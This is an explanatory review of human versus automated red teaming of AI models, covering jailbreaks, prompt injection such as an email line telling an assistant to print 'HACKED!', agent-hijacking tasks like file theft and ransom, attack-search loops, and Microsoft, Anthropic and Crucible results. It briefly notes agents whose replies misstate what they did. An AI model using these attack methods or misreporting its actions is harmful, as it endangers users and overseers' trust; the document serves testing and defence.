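# Human and automated red teaming of AI systems: who should go first, and how findings are passed on

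## What red teaming is, and why the order of work can matter

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures before someone hostile does. The name comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes how American planners used the same colours in Cold War exercises, with the Soviet Union as red, and how the National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to probe classified computer systems. The term spread through the AI field after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

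The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines AI red teaming as structured testing, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. This definition is broad enough to include the people, data and software around a model, but Majumdar and colleagues complain that most teams attack only the model.

In manual red teaming, a person writes each attack and reads each response. In automated red teaming, a program, often a language model, writes the attacks, sends them and scores the responses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the state of the art as a mix of the two, but says that red teams still sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

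A team that uses both people and software for red teaming has to put them in some order. In people-first work, people explore and software then repeats, varies or scales what they found, as at Microsoft and Anthropic. In automation-first work, software searches and people then select from its output, deepen it or check it. A handoff is the point at which a finding, or a half-finished line of attack, passes between a person and software. A seed is an example or idea that an automated search starts from.

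### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and a harmless test

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text planted in material an AI reads, such as a web page or email, to make it act against its user. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the hostile text.) Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the victims differ. Jailbreakers usually want content that could harm the public, while prompt injection harms a particular user, for instance by leaking private data or deleting files.

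Testers can check for prompt injection without doing anything dangerous. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise an email, and the email contains a line telling the assistant to print only "HACKED!". The attack succeeds if the assistant prints that word instead of a summary. Researchers have tested at least one published defence with a fixed phrase of this kind, which a simple program can recognise. Similarly, in a capture-the-flag challenge, a type of security exercise, testers prove they have succeeded by obtaining a hidden string.

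### The loop that people and software share

Nasr and colleagues describe human and automated attackers as running the same four-step loop: propose, score, select, update. In the email test, the attacker proposes several wordings of the planted line and sends each to the assistant. The attacker then scores the replies, counting a plain summary as a failure, the bare word as a success, and a summary that remarks on the odd instruction as something in between. The attacker keeps the wordings that came closest to success, revises them and sends the next batch.

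The machinery inside each step varies a lot. A person proposes from experience, scores by reading, and revises on a hunch about why the last try failed. In the reinforcement-learning attack that Nasr and colleagues built, a language model suggests wordings and receives a score for each, and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. Their search attack works more like breeding: a language model makes changes to the surviving attacks, and the best offspring go into the next round. Against defences that try to detect attacks, the search also received the detector's confidence score, a finer signal than a person gets from a bare refusal. (People as a group still beat the search in the contest that accompanied these experiments.)

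People and software can hand work to each other at any step of the loop. People can supply seeds that software uses to propose attempts, or software can run a thousand attempts and let a person select from them.

Scoring is the step where software most often goes wrong. An automated grader is a model or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, and the loop favors whatever attacks the grader scores highly, including those it scores wrongly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open-weight models and graded the replies in several ways. One method, which works through translation, succeeded on 96.0% of requests when the grader only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent. It succeeded on 2.7% when the grader was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was.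 The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Findings are also harder to check when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions as well as writing text. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming services, notes that an agent's reply can suggest it complied when it never took the action, and that an agent can take an action that its reply doesn't show. Somebody therefore has to triage the reported findings, which means separating the real ones from the false ones and ranking the real ones by severity. Nasr and colleagues checked all of their attacks by hand for this reason.

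### What a success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which an attack achieves its goal. The two rates can differ widely for the same model. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public prompt-injection contest in which 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Those successes were spread across 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker who needs only one way in.

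Much of the gap comes from repeated attempts. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries, even though the attack itself has not improved. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took five malicious tasks that planted text might induce an agent to perform and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If the chance had been 57% per try in every case, 25 independent tries would have succeeded at least once in practically all of them, so in some cases the attack must have failed almost every time.

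The choice between per-scenario and per-attempt success rates matters a good deal when comparing people with software, because software can make far more attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher score came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, while the other method had only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested a much cruder method on Meta's Llama 2. They sent each of 160 requests 50 times, unaltered, at a setting that makes the model's output more random, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Per-scenario rates will therefore tend to favor whichever side makes more attempts, usually the software, while per-attempt rates will favor a careful person who makes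 few.

Neither version shows how many distinct flaws there are. Dziemian and colleagues found a cluster of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all built by one participant from one template. The template worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models. One could report this as 63 successes, 21 broken scenarios or a single flaw. The last is probably closest to what a developer planning a repair would want to know.

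Coverage is a separate measure of how much of the range of possible failures a red team has tested for. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, treats a full view of a system's "harm surface" as the main aim of the practice. Without good coverage, a test that finds no failures means little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that failing to identify a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

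### Why a high rate can go with trivial findings

Severity is how much harm a flaw could do if someone used it, and a success rate doesn't measure that. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger, through running a malicious script, to stealing and deleting a user's five largest files and demanding a ransom for them. The 57% average gives each task the same weight, although success rates differed widely between tasks, so a tester could raise it by adding more innocuous emails to the set. CAISI warned against dismissing data theft merely because hijacks of that sort seldom worked.

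Something like this happens by accident in published test sets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests mentioned above, which an earlier study had compiled as examples of what AI companies forbid. Several asked for nothing objectionable, such as tips for using adult dating apps. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the set without a jailbreak, and 80% or more in some categories. Only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, so a high answer rate in a category like that is weak evidence about a model's safety.

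Even when the requests are sound, milder categories can dominate the successes. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), models without a jailbreak applied gave unsafe replies to 20.31% of requests for sexual content, compared with 3.65% for indiscriminate weapons and 1.56% for violent crimes. Rewarding an automated search for raw success pushes it toward the easier categories, unless its designers weight the score by harm or make the search spread its attempts across categories. A prize for the number of successes gives people the same incentive.

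One way to put severity back in is to score the request and the response separately. Scale, a company that tests models for AI developers and other clients, does this for cyber misuse, where the same tool can protect a network or break into one. Graders first judge what the user asked for from the prompt alone, because the same prompt looks innocent beside a harmless reply and malicious beside a dangerous one (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). Then they judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user given an explanation would still have to write the code and find a target, while a user given working code would only have to aim it.

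The two scores together determine whether a finding is rated critical (P0), high (P1) or medium (P2). The more harmful the request, the less help the model has to give for its response to count as a failure. If the user names a victim, describing a method is already a failure, but if the question is defensive, the model fails only if it provides working attack code. A working scanner can therefore be rated medium if the user wanted it to check their own code, or critical if the request singled out somebody else's system. Graders score the conversation as a whole, since an attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless. They also disregard cover stories.

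The method requires judgement, and its ratings measure how obvious the danger should have been to the model, which is slightly different from potential damage. The scanner in the medium finding, for example, would work just as well against a stranger's network. The scheme would need some adapting for prompt injection, where the user's request is innocent and the hostile one comes from somebody else. Still, unlike a bare success rate, it separates a model that explained a port scan from one that built a weapon for a named target.

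### When the order changes the result

Suppose people and software search the same unchanged system, each with a fixed budget, and neither learns anything from the other. If people find a given flaw with probability *p* and software finds it with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), whichever goes first. The same holds for every other flaw, so the order doesn't affect the expected number of flaws found. Under these conditions, a team might as well run both at once.

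Order matters only if something passes between the two searches. That can happen in three ways.

Order can matter because whoever goes first can pass on a finding that the other could not have reached alone, or would have reached much later. CAISI's work with the UK AI Security Institute suggests how useful one good finding can be. Their joint red team developed new attacks on one set of tasks in a simulated workplace, then tried them on tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. When a person finds an attack that works this broadly, software can try many variations of it. But passing on a finding can also narrow the search, because a search that starts from one idea may never get beyond similar ones.

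Running software first can save experts time, because they can skip the obvious failures it has already listed and work on something else. This only helps if they read the list and trust it, and the list may be wrong where the grader made errors.

A developer may fix the flaws found in the first search before the second begins. The second search then covers a different system, which has fewer easy flaws to take up effort and may have new ones introduced by the fixes.

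An invented example shows how the first two of these can conflict. A model has many common, minor flaws and one rare, severe family of flaws, consisting of an opening and 20 variants of it. Experts have 10 hours, and each hour they spend looking for the rare family gives them a 10% chance of finding the opening. Software cannot find the opening by itself, but if given the opening as a seed, it finds all 20 variants.

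If the experts go first, they spend 4 of their 10 hours on the common flaws, which anyone would run into. Each of the remaining 6 hours gives them a 10% chance of finding a first severe flaw in the family, so their overall chance is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. If they find one, software uses it to find 20 more, so the expected number of severe flaws found is 0.47 × 21, or about 9.8.

If the software goes first and clears the common flaws, the experts can spend all 10 hours on the rare family, and their chance of finding a flaw in it rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. But the software has already finished its run, so nobody follows up by searching for the rest of the family. The expected number of severe flaws found is 0.65.

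Which order is better depends on the goal. A developer checking before release whether a model has any severe hole should prefer automation-first (65%). One who wants to know how far the hole extends, or who needs many examples to train a repair, should prefer people-first (9.8). The choice also depends on what counts as one flaw. If one repair closes all 21 flaws, they are really one flaw, and automation-first is better. If each variant needs its own repair, people-first is far ahead, and it would lead even if software could add only one variant to each opening (0.94 against 0.65).

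The example assumes that experts can't ignore the common flaws from the start. If they could, people-first would give them the full 65% and the variants too, and starting with software would gain nothing. The example also assumes that software can use the seed. If it couldn't, people-first would lose its advantage. A real team would have to check both assumptions.

Alternating between software and experts gives both benefits. Software finds the common flaws first, experts spend their 10 hours looking for the rare family, and software runs again on whatever they find. The chance of finding the rare family stays at 65%, and the expected number of severe flaws found rises to 13.7. This requires an extra automated run and someone's time to triage the results.

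## People first at Microsoft and Anthropic: experts explore, tools repeat and widen

Microsoft and Anthropic both describe having experts explore a system before software takes over. They explain how the handoff works and why they chose it, but neither describes a second team that tested the same system in the opposite order. Their accounts therefore can't show whether starting with automation would have found more serious flaws.

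### Microsoft: more products than testers

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to look for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool older kinds of machine-learning model. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the work grew as models began to handle images and sound and to use outside tools, which gave attackers more ways in, and as the company built many more AI products. By October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Testing everything by hand had become impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source Python toolkit.

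PyRIT starts from a goal set by a person. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an email assistant will pass a scammer's link on to its user. The tester writes one attempt as a seed, and PyRIT can produce variations of it, convert them into other forms, send them and score the replies. It can also run published attack strategies in which a language model revises its attack after each answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with finding important flaws faster and covering more risks, though they give no before-and-after counts.

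Repetition matters because a tester can't tell from one harmful reply how often the same prompt would work, why it worked, or what else would work. Software can estimate the rate by sending the prompt many times, and trying variations helps a little with the other two questions. More runs won't resolve whether the reply is bad enough to count as harm, which is often debatable.

Microsoft leaves that judgement to people, along with choosing which risks to test, designing attacks that run through several parts of a product, and defining new kinds of harm. Its testers work backwards from the possible damage to the ways an attacker could cause it. This can avoid pointless tests, such as trying elaborate encodings on a small model that may be unable to decode them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models grade replies well enough for hate speech or explicit sexual content. They are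 less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, where the team has brought in specialists. The team also wants testers who know other languages and cultures, and who can judge how a reply would come across to someone in distress.

None of the paper's five case studies compares human testers with automated tools, but two reasonably support starting with people. In one, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress, including a person who had lost a loved one. Such users aren't attacking the chatbot, so there would be no reason for an automated search for jailbreaks to imitate them. Microsoft was also still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to define a good reply. In the other, testers connected a model to speech software to see whether it could scam a victim by voice. This exposed a risk that appears only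 when someone combines the model with other tools.

The remaining three cases are weaker evidence. Testers found one model much easier to jailbreak through its image input than through its text input, but a tool that tried both would probably have found this too. To check an image generator for gender bias, testers described scenes with, say, a secretary and a boss, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. They came up with the test, but software can send the prompts. The last case was a security hole in a video-processing service, caused by an outdated component, and the testers began with a scan, which a tool can run.

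One operation outside the case studies is a better example of human skill. Using hostile text they wrote by hand, the testers got a product to reveal its internal functions, then to write a script that ran them, and used the script to take private user data. An automated search that scored each reply for harm would probably have discarded the first step, because a list of function names is harmless.

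Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in January 2025, though, and software has since become much better at multi-step technical attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, lists 245 working exploits by Mythos 5.1 in 250 trials on the Firefox browser. People are no longer the only ones who can chain steps together well, although attacking a browser is a different job from working out how an AI product might fail its users.

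Bullwinkel and colleagues also defend simple, hand-made attacks because real attackers use them. In their experience, these often work as well as attacks that calculate a damaging input from a model's internals. The calculated attacks take more computing power and need access that most commercial systems don't give. But they are only one kind of automation. PyRIT's strategies have a language model write ordinary text and don't need that access.

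### The break-fix cycle on Phi-3

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. For Phi-3, a family of small language models from 2024, the company alternated the two jobs in a "break-fix" cycle. Testers attacked the model, developers changed it to resist what the testers had found, and the cycle repeated until the model held up against a wide range of attacks.

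The question of who goes first comes up again in every round of such a cycle. Software is well suited to checking that old attacks no longer work. It is less clear who should look for flaws introduced by the repair, since the old attacks may not reveal them. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that repairs can introduce new flaws, and suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack and defence continue together, may do more to raise the cost of attacks than a single round of red teaming.

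The Phi-3 findings aren't broken down by round, or by whether a person or a tool made them. The cycle is therefore a useful record of how Microsoft organised the work, but it offers no evidence about whether people or tools found the worse flaws.

### Anthropic: from crowdworkers to repeatable tests

In 2022 Anthropic had crowdworkers attack its models by hand. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a short summary of the work, gives two uses for such attacks. They reveal weaknesses and help the developer decide which to fix first, and they supply data for building safer systems. People outside the company can use the data too. According to Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, one dataset the company released has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times.

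A crowdworker can tell when a chatbot is abusive, but probably not whether its advice about a pathogen is correct. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a project in which the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts. The experts learned to jailbreak a version of the model that lacked the monitoring used on Anthropic's public products. The model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers infrequently in most areas, but more often in some. Anthropic found that changes to training reduced the harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect a series of them. It also wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests it could rerun.

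By June 2024 Anthropic was presenting this as a general method. *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that the company had published an overview of its red-teaming practices and called on the industry to standardise them. VentureBeat quoted the company's aim of "an iterative process from qualitative red teaming to the development of automated evaluations". OpenAI describes a similar use for its outside testers' findings. The handoff has four steps: an expert finds a problem, someone writes a description of the threat, a language model generates variants, and the company keeps the result as a test for later models.

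The finding depends on the expert knowing what to ask and when to doubt the answer. In the 2026 biology tests, Anthropic's red teamers recorded the model making scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and giving figures that turned out to be guesses. People tended to catch such errors if they knew how to challenge the model, and to carry them forward if they didn't. An automated search could also miss them, since a confident wrong answer looks much like a right one.

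The written description needs to cover more than the fact that the model answered a dangerous question. In the 2023 project, Anthropic and its experts defined what information is dangerous, how it combines to cause harm, and how accurately and often the model would have to provide it. Causing harm can take many correct pieces in sequence, so one alarming reply often isn't enough. A grader that judged each reply alone could raise false alarms.

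In Anthropic's 2026 tests of long conversations, a policy expert first writes a specification of an imaginary user's persona, objectives and tactics. Another Claude model then plays that user in conversation with the model under test. A new set on covert influence campaigns has 16 scenarios, and software generates ten conversations from each, 160 in all. The request may look like an ordinary job, such as sorting posts or debugging code, and the imaginary user gradually reveals the deception.

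A set of conversations becomes a repeatable test once it has fixed rules for grading. In the influence set, partial help towards a harmful goal counts as a failure even if the model stops before finishing. The score is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, and Anthropic can compare it between models or between versions of a product. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately 60% of the time when used directly through the developers' interface. On Anthropic's own website, where a system prompt (standing instructions) guides it, the figure was 94%. The margins of error, 14 and 7 percentage points, are too small to explain the gap.

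Tests made this way can be hard to get right and go out of date. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warned that many existing tests were poor indicators of what a model could do or how safe it was. Three years later, the company plans to drop an automated test of whether a model can design DNA that escapes screening by gene-synthesis companies, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work. The grader may reject valid approaches and pass invalid designs. If someone makes a mistake when turning an expert's idea into an automated test, the test also repeats that mistake on every new model.

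### Who does what in 2026

Anthropic's software now does some exploring too. An agent called rewind-attacker plays a human red teamer trying to get help with cyberattacks. It can make up to 400 calls to the model under test, is told which requests the safeguards blocked, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else. Its goals are concrete, such as encrypting files inside a sealed test environment, so a program can check whether the attack happened. Anthropic still sets the goals, and before the September 2026 tests it dropped two tasks and added seven.

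After the software had run, Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts of the simulated conversations and noticed patterns that a score wouldn't reveal. The model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation. When users talked about self-harm, it sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even while discouraging it. The company added wording to its website's system prompt to prevent this, which partly worked. Experts had defined the tests, but people found the problems by reading what the software produced, as they would in automation-first work.

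Outside testers also mix the two methods. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and sent over 6,500 requests, so tools probably sent some of them. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one was behaviour its policy permits and six had produced no working exploit. The other four had produced working exploits, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the crucial parts. The successful approaches took a lot of manual work, and each suited only its own task.

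Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, tested the same safeguards with an automated attacker that had learned partly from techniques on its contest platform. The attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 questions and no working exploit in 24 code scenarios. The tasks behind Trajectory Labs' four exploits were different, and only Trajectory Labs is known to have brought in a second model to finish them, so the two results don't show that manual work is more effective.

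Anthropic still relies mainly on people to test for the gravest risks. Its expert panels score how much a model helps with a catastrophic plan, from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. When so few experts disagree this widely, the choice of experts could affect the result as much as the choice of model.

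MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence from outside, found that Anthropic's judgement about novel chemical and biological weapons depends mostly on this kind of red teaming. The company used human teams again for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to passages of the model's system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's threshold but isn't convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time.

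### Who decides what counts as a failure

The best argument for starting with people is that only people can decide what counts as a failure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2024), made this argument after a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, where participants looked for flaws in a single language model. Participants had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad reply, so they used Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Safety Institute that can automate repeated prompting, but it couldn't identify which replies were bad. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, which described how the model was supposed to behave. Even with that definition, judges worked through the weekend to assess every report by hand.

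More capable software doesn't fully answer CSET's argument, because part of the decision is a matter of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but its safeguards block the same work on compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't. A red-teaming agent could find out by trial which requests the safeguards block, but somebody has to tell it which ones they should block. When the company changes its policy, behavior that used to count as a failure can become acceptable. One of the 11 reports from Trajectory Labs didn't count because the model had found and patched a vulnerability, which the policy allows.

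But this argument doesn't fully justify putting people first. People have to define failure before anyone can score an attack, but that doesn't mean they have to make the first attacks. A team could write its policy, let software search for violations, and then have experts explore the results in more depth. The case for exploring by hand is stronger where nobody has a policy yet, as in Microsoft's example of distressed users. People also don't always define failure clearly. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher result in its biology exercise would have crossed the threshold.

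Starting with experts also has a drawback, because their first ideas may limit the automated search. The 160 influence conversations, for example, come from only 16 scenarios. If results within a scenario have a correlation of *ρ*, the 160 conversations estimate the average failure rate about as precisely as 160/(1 + 9*ρ*) independent ones would. For an assumed *ρ* of 0.5, that is 29. Generating more conversations from the same scenarios would make the estimate for those scenarios more precise but wouldn't cover any new ones.

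Anthropic's previous influence tests covered tactics such as fake accounts, bot networks and simulated grassroots support. The new tests also cover less obvious help that looks like office work. A model could have scored well on the old tests while freely giving such help, and generating more variants of the old scenarios would not have revealed the problem.

A starting idea can narrow people's searches too. Anthropic gives government red teamers a list of known vulnerabilities and details of its safeguards so that they can aim at promising areas. This saves time, but it could steer them towards the kinds of weakness that the company already understands. To learn how much a starting idea narrows a search, someone would have to run the same search with and without it.

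One remedy is to let software open the conversations. Faculty, a British AI company, describes in *Beyond manual red teaming* a tool called ARES that holds conversations with a model automatically and lets an expert take over at any point. Faculty tried it in a comparative experiment with seven biology experts and two models, and warns against reading much into numbers from so small a group. With this design, the search no longer depends on the expert's first idea, but it may be limited by the habits of the model that does the exploring. Anthropic's red teamers, both experts and generalists, found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it.

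## Crucible: manual and automated attacks on the same 30 challenges

Microsoft and Anthropic each described one way of working, without comparing it with another. Data from Dreadnode, an AI security company, come closer to a comparison. On Crucible, its free practice platform, some people typed their attacks by hand and others ran scripts against the same targets. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days ending in March 2025.

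The 30 challenges are capture-the-flag exercises. In the simpler ones, a chatbot has instructions not to reveal a secret string. In others, the user has to get data out of a database that a model guards, or make an AI agent run commands on a computer. Crucible checks the string automatically, so the number of solves doesn't depend on a fallible grader.

Users could type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which Crucible supplied sample Python code. The median user made 18 attempts, while one user made 37,698, more than a sixth of all attempts. About 41% of users solved none of the challenges.

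### How the researchers told scripts from people

Crucible's logs don't directly show whether a person or a program wrote each message, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They divided each user's messages on a challenge into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than five minutes. They used simple rules for the clearest sessions, classifying a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had 10 or fewer. They also labelled 159 sessions by hand.

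They used these labels to train a classifier, which relied most on the number of requests, followed by the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing. They then gave the sessions it flagged as possibly automated, along with the messages, to two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, and labelled a session automated if either model classified it that way.

Mulla and colleagues labelled 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. The two models' labels often differed, with Claude flagging 580 sessions and GPT-4o 881. GPT-4o's count alone is higher than the final total, which doesn't fit the stated rule. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

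### Higher success with automation, faster solves by hand

In the main results, a case is all of one user's sessions on one challenge, and it is either solved or unsolved. It counts as automated if any of those sessions was automated.

| Type of case | Cases | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 241 | 69.5% |
| – Automated only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
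| – Mixed | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |

The headline figure of 69.5% combines the last two rows. The 123 purely automated solves and 118 mixed ones make 241 out of 347 cases, and those 347 are 5.2% of all cases. Mulla and colleagues also incorrectly describe 5.2% as the share of users who automated and as the share of attacks.

Automated cases produced most of the attacks. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. These can't be averages per session, because 868 automated sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the whole dataset. They fit as averages per case, since 347 automated cases and 6,280 manual ones would give about 214,200 attempts (347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8.0). If so, automated cases account for roughly three quarters of all attempts.

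Counting by attempt instead of by scenario therefore reverses the result. Automated cases were more likely to end in a solve, but they took about 680 attempts per solve, compared with about 17 for manual cases. The share of cases solved matters more on a platform that allows unlimited free attempts, while the number of attempts per solve might matter more against a company that blocks accounts after a few suspicious messages.

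People who succeeded by hand were also quicker, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solves. That is a ratio of 7.7, although Mulla and colleagues give 5.2. They warn against reading much into the difference, because somebody who solves a challenge in a minute has no reason to write a script. The slower automated times therefore partly reflect which challenges were left for scripts to solve.

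The clock also ran from the first attempt to the successful one, including any breaks, which makes mean solve times misleading. On one challenge, whatistheflag4, manual solves were faster than automated ones by the median (3.9 minutes against 25.8) but much slower by the mean (321 hours against about 36 minutes), presumably because a few people came back weeks later.

### Did automation cause the higher success rate?

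Users chose whether to automate, so the 22-point gap may partly reflect who automated and on which challenges. Mulla and colleagues point out that harder challenges give people more reason to write a script. On popcorn, a database challenge, for example, 85% of users automated, and nobody solved it by hand.

Differences between challenges don't explain the overall gap, though. Weighting each challenge's manual success rate by its number of automated cases still gives a manual average of about 48%. Popcorn and deeptweak, another challenge that nobody solved by hand, contribute a good deal to the gap. Without them, the weighted manual rate rises to about 54%, against 72% for automated cases. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but many of those comparisons mean little because some challenges had only one or two automated solves.

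Differences between the people are harder to adjust for. Someone who can write a script to attack a chatbot probably knows more about security than the average visitor, and has probably decided to stay for a while. A visitor who typed three messages and left counts as a manual failure. Long sessions were also more likely to be labeled automated, so someone who kept typing by hand could have been counted as automated. Both effects would widen the gap in success rates. A script that succeeded within 10 requests would count as manual, which would narrow the gap, but this was probably less common.

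Persistence alone could matter a lot, since repeated attempts raise the chance of a solve whether a person or a script makes them. Adjusting fully for the number of attempts would be wrong, however, because making attempts easy to repeat is much of the point of automation. Mulla and colleagues describe a popcorn session in which a script failed 613 times and succeeded on the next attempt, and few people would have typed that many messages.

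Researchers could answer some of these questions with Crucible's data. Comparing the same user's manual and automated cases would reduce the effect of differences in skill, and comparing success after the first 10 or 50 attempts would show how much the results depend on the number of tries. Randomly assigning people to work with or without scripts would be even better. The study shows that people who automated solved more challenges, and automation probably helped them. The study doesn't show that the average manual user would have gained 22 points by automating.

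### Why mixed cases did worse

Mulla and colleagues recommend a people-first approach, using human creativity to find promising attacks and then software to explore variations on them. The mixed cases, where one might expect to see this approach, had a success rate 13.8 percentage points lower than purely automated ones. If the cases are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

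The most plausible explanation for the mixed group's lower success rate is that people switched methods when they were stuck. Anyone who started by hand and succeeded quickly was counted in the manual group, so those who went on to write a script were mostly people whose first ideas had failed, often on a challenge they found hard. Others may have started with a script and tried typing by hand after it failed. Either way, the mixed group ends up with more of the difficult cases, so its lower success rate is weak evidence about whether combining the methods helps.

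The 63.1% could even be evidence for having people go first. If every mixed case began with somebody failing by hand, solving 63% of those challenges after adding a script might be a very good result. Testing this would require a comparison with people who were equally stuck and carried on by hand, and the published figures don't identify them.

Mulla and colleagues also don't report which method came first in the 187 mixed cases, although Crucible recorded the time of every attempt. They plot one session that alternates between typing and automation, and say this pattern often means that a user is building a script, checking its results and running it again. Without a breakdown by order, readers can't tell whether starting by hand is better than starting with a script.

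The purely automated cases don't clearly show automation going first either, because somebody had to write each script and may have got the idea elsewhere. For example, six of the challenges form a series in which the user must extract a secret from a chatbot. A user could have solved the first by hand and turned that solution into a script for the second, which would then count as purely automated even though a person had found the attack.

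The solve rate also doesn't measure severity. Extracting a meaningless string from a chatbot counts as much as making an agent run forbidden commands. Three challenges that involved running forbidden commands, brig1, brig2 and turtle, were among the hardest, with solve rates of 4%, 7% and 11%. Judging from the rounded percentages, about 5 of 25 automated cases on these three succeeded, compared with about 29 of 526 manual ones. Automation may therefore also help with more serious attacks, but 5 solves are too few to rely on, and the same selection problems apply.

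Dreadnode has a commercial interest in the result because it offers software for automated red teaming. It has also cited the gap between 69.5% and 47.6% as a reason to have AI agents do red teaming.

### AI agents on Crucible

In the Crucible study, automation usually meant a person using a script. Two months later, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents that worked alone. It gave 12 language models 70 Crucible challenges, many of them outside the original 30. Each model received the same description and starter code as a human user, could write and run Python, and had up to 100 steps to find the string. Most models had ten tries at each challenge.

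The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. Across all models, the success rate was 31.7% on easy challenges, 10.7% on medium ones and 1.8% on hard ones. Only two of the 12 models in AIRTBench solved a majority of the challenges, even when one success in ten tries counted as solving a challenge, though Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* says recent research has shown agents solving the majority of such challenges.

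People and agents had different strengths. Only 4 of the 69 people who tried turtle had solved it, but three models each solved it once, each in a different way. People had also solved at least five challenges that no model solved, including popcorn, which 10 of 26 people had solved by then. The Crucible study found only automated solves of popcorn, so people directing scripts had evidently solved a challenge that agents working alone could not. The agents' fixed limit on steps may have contributed to their failure.

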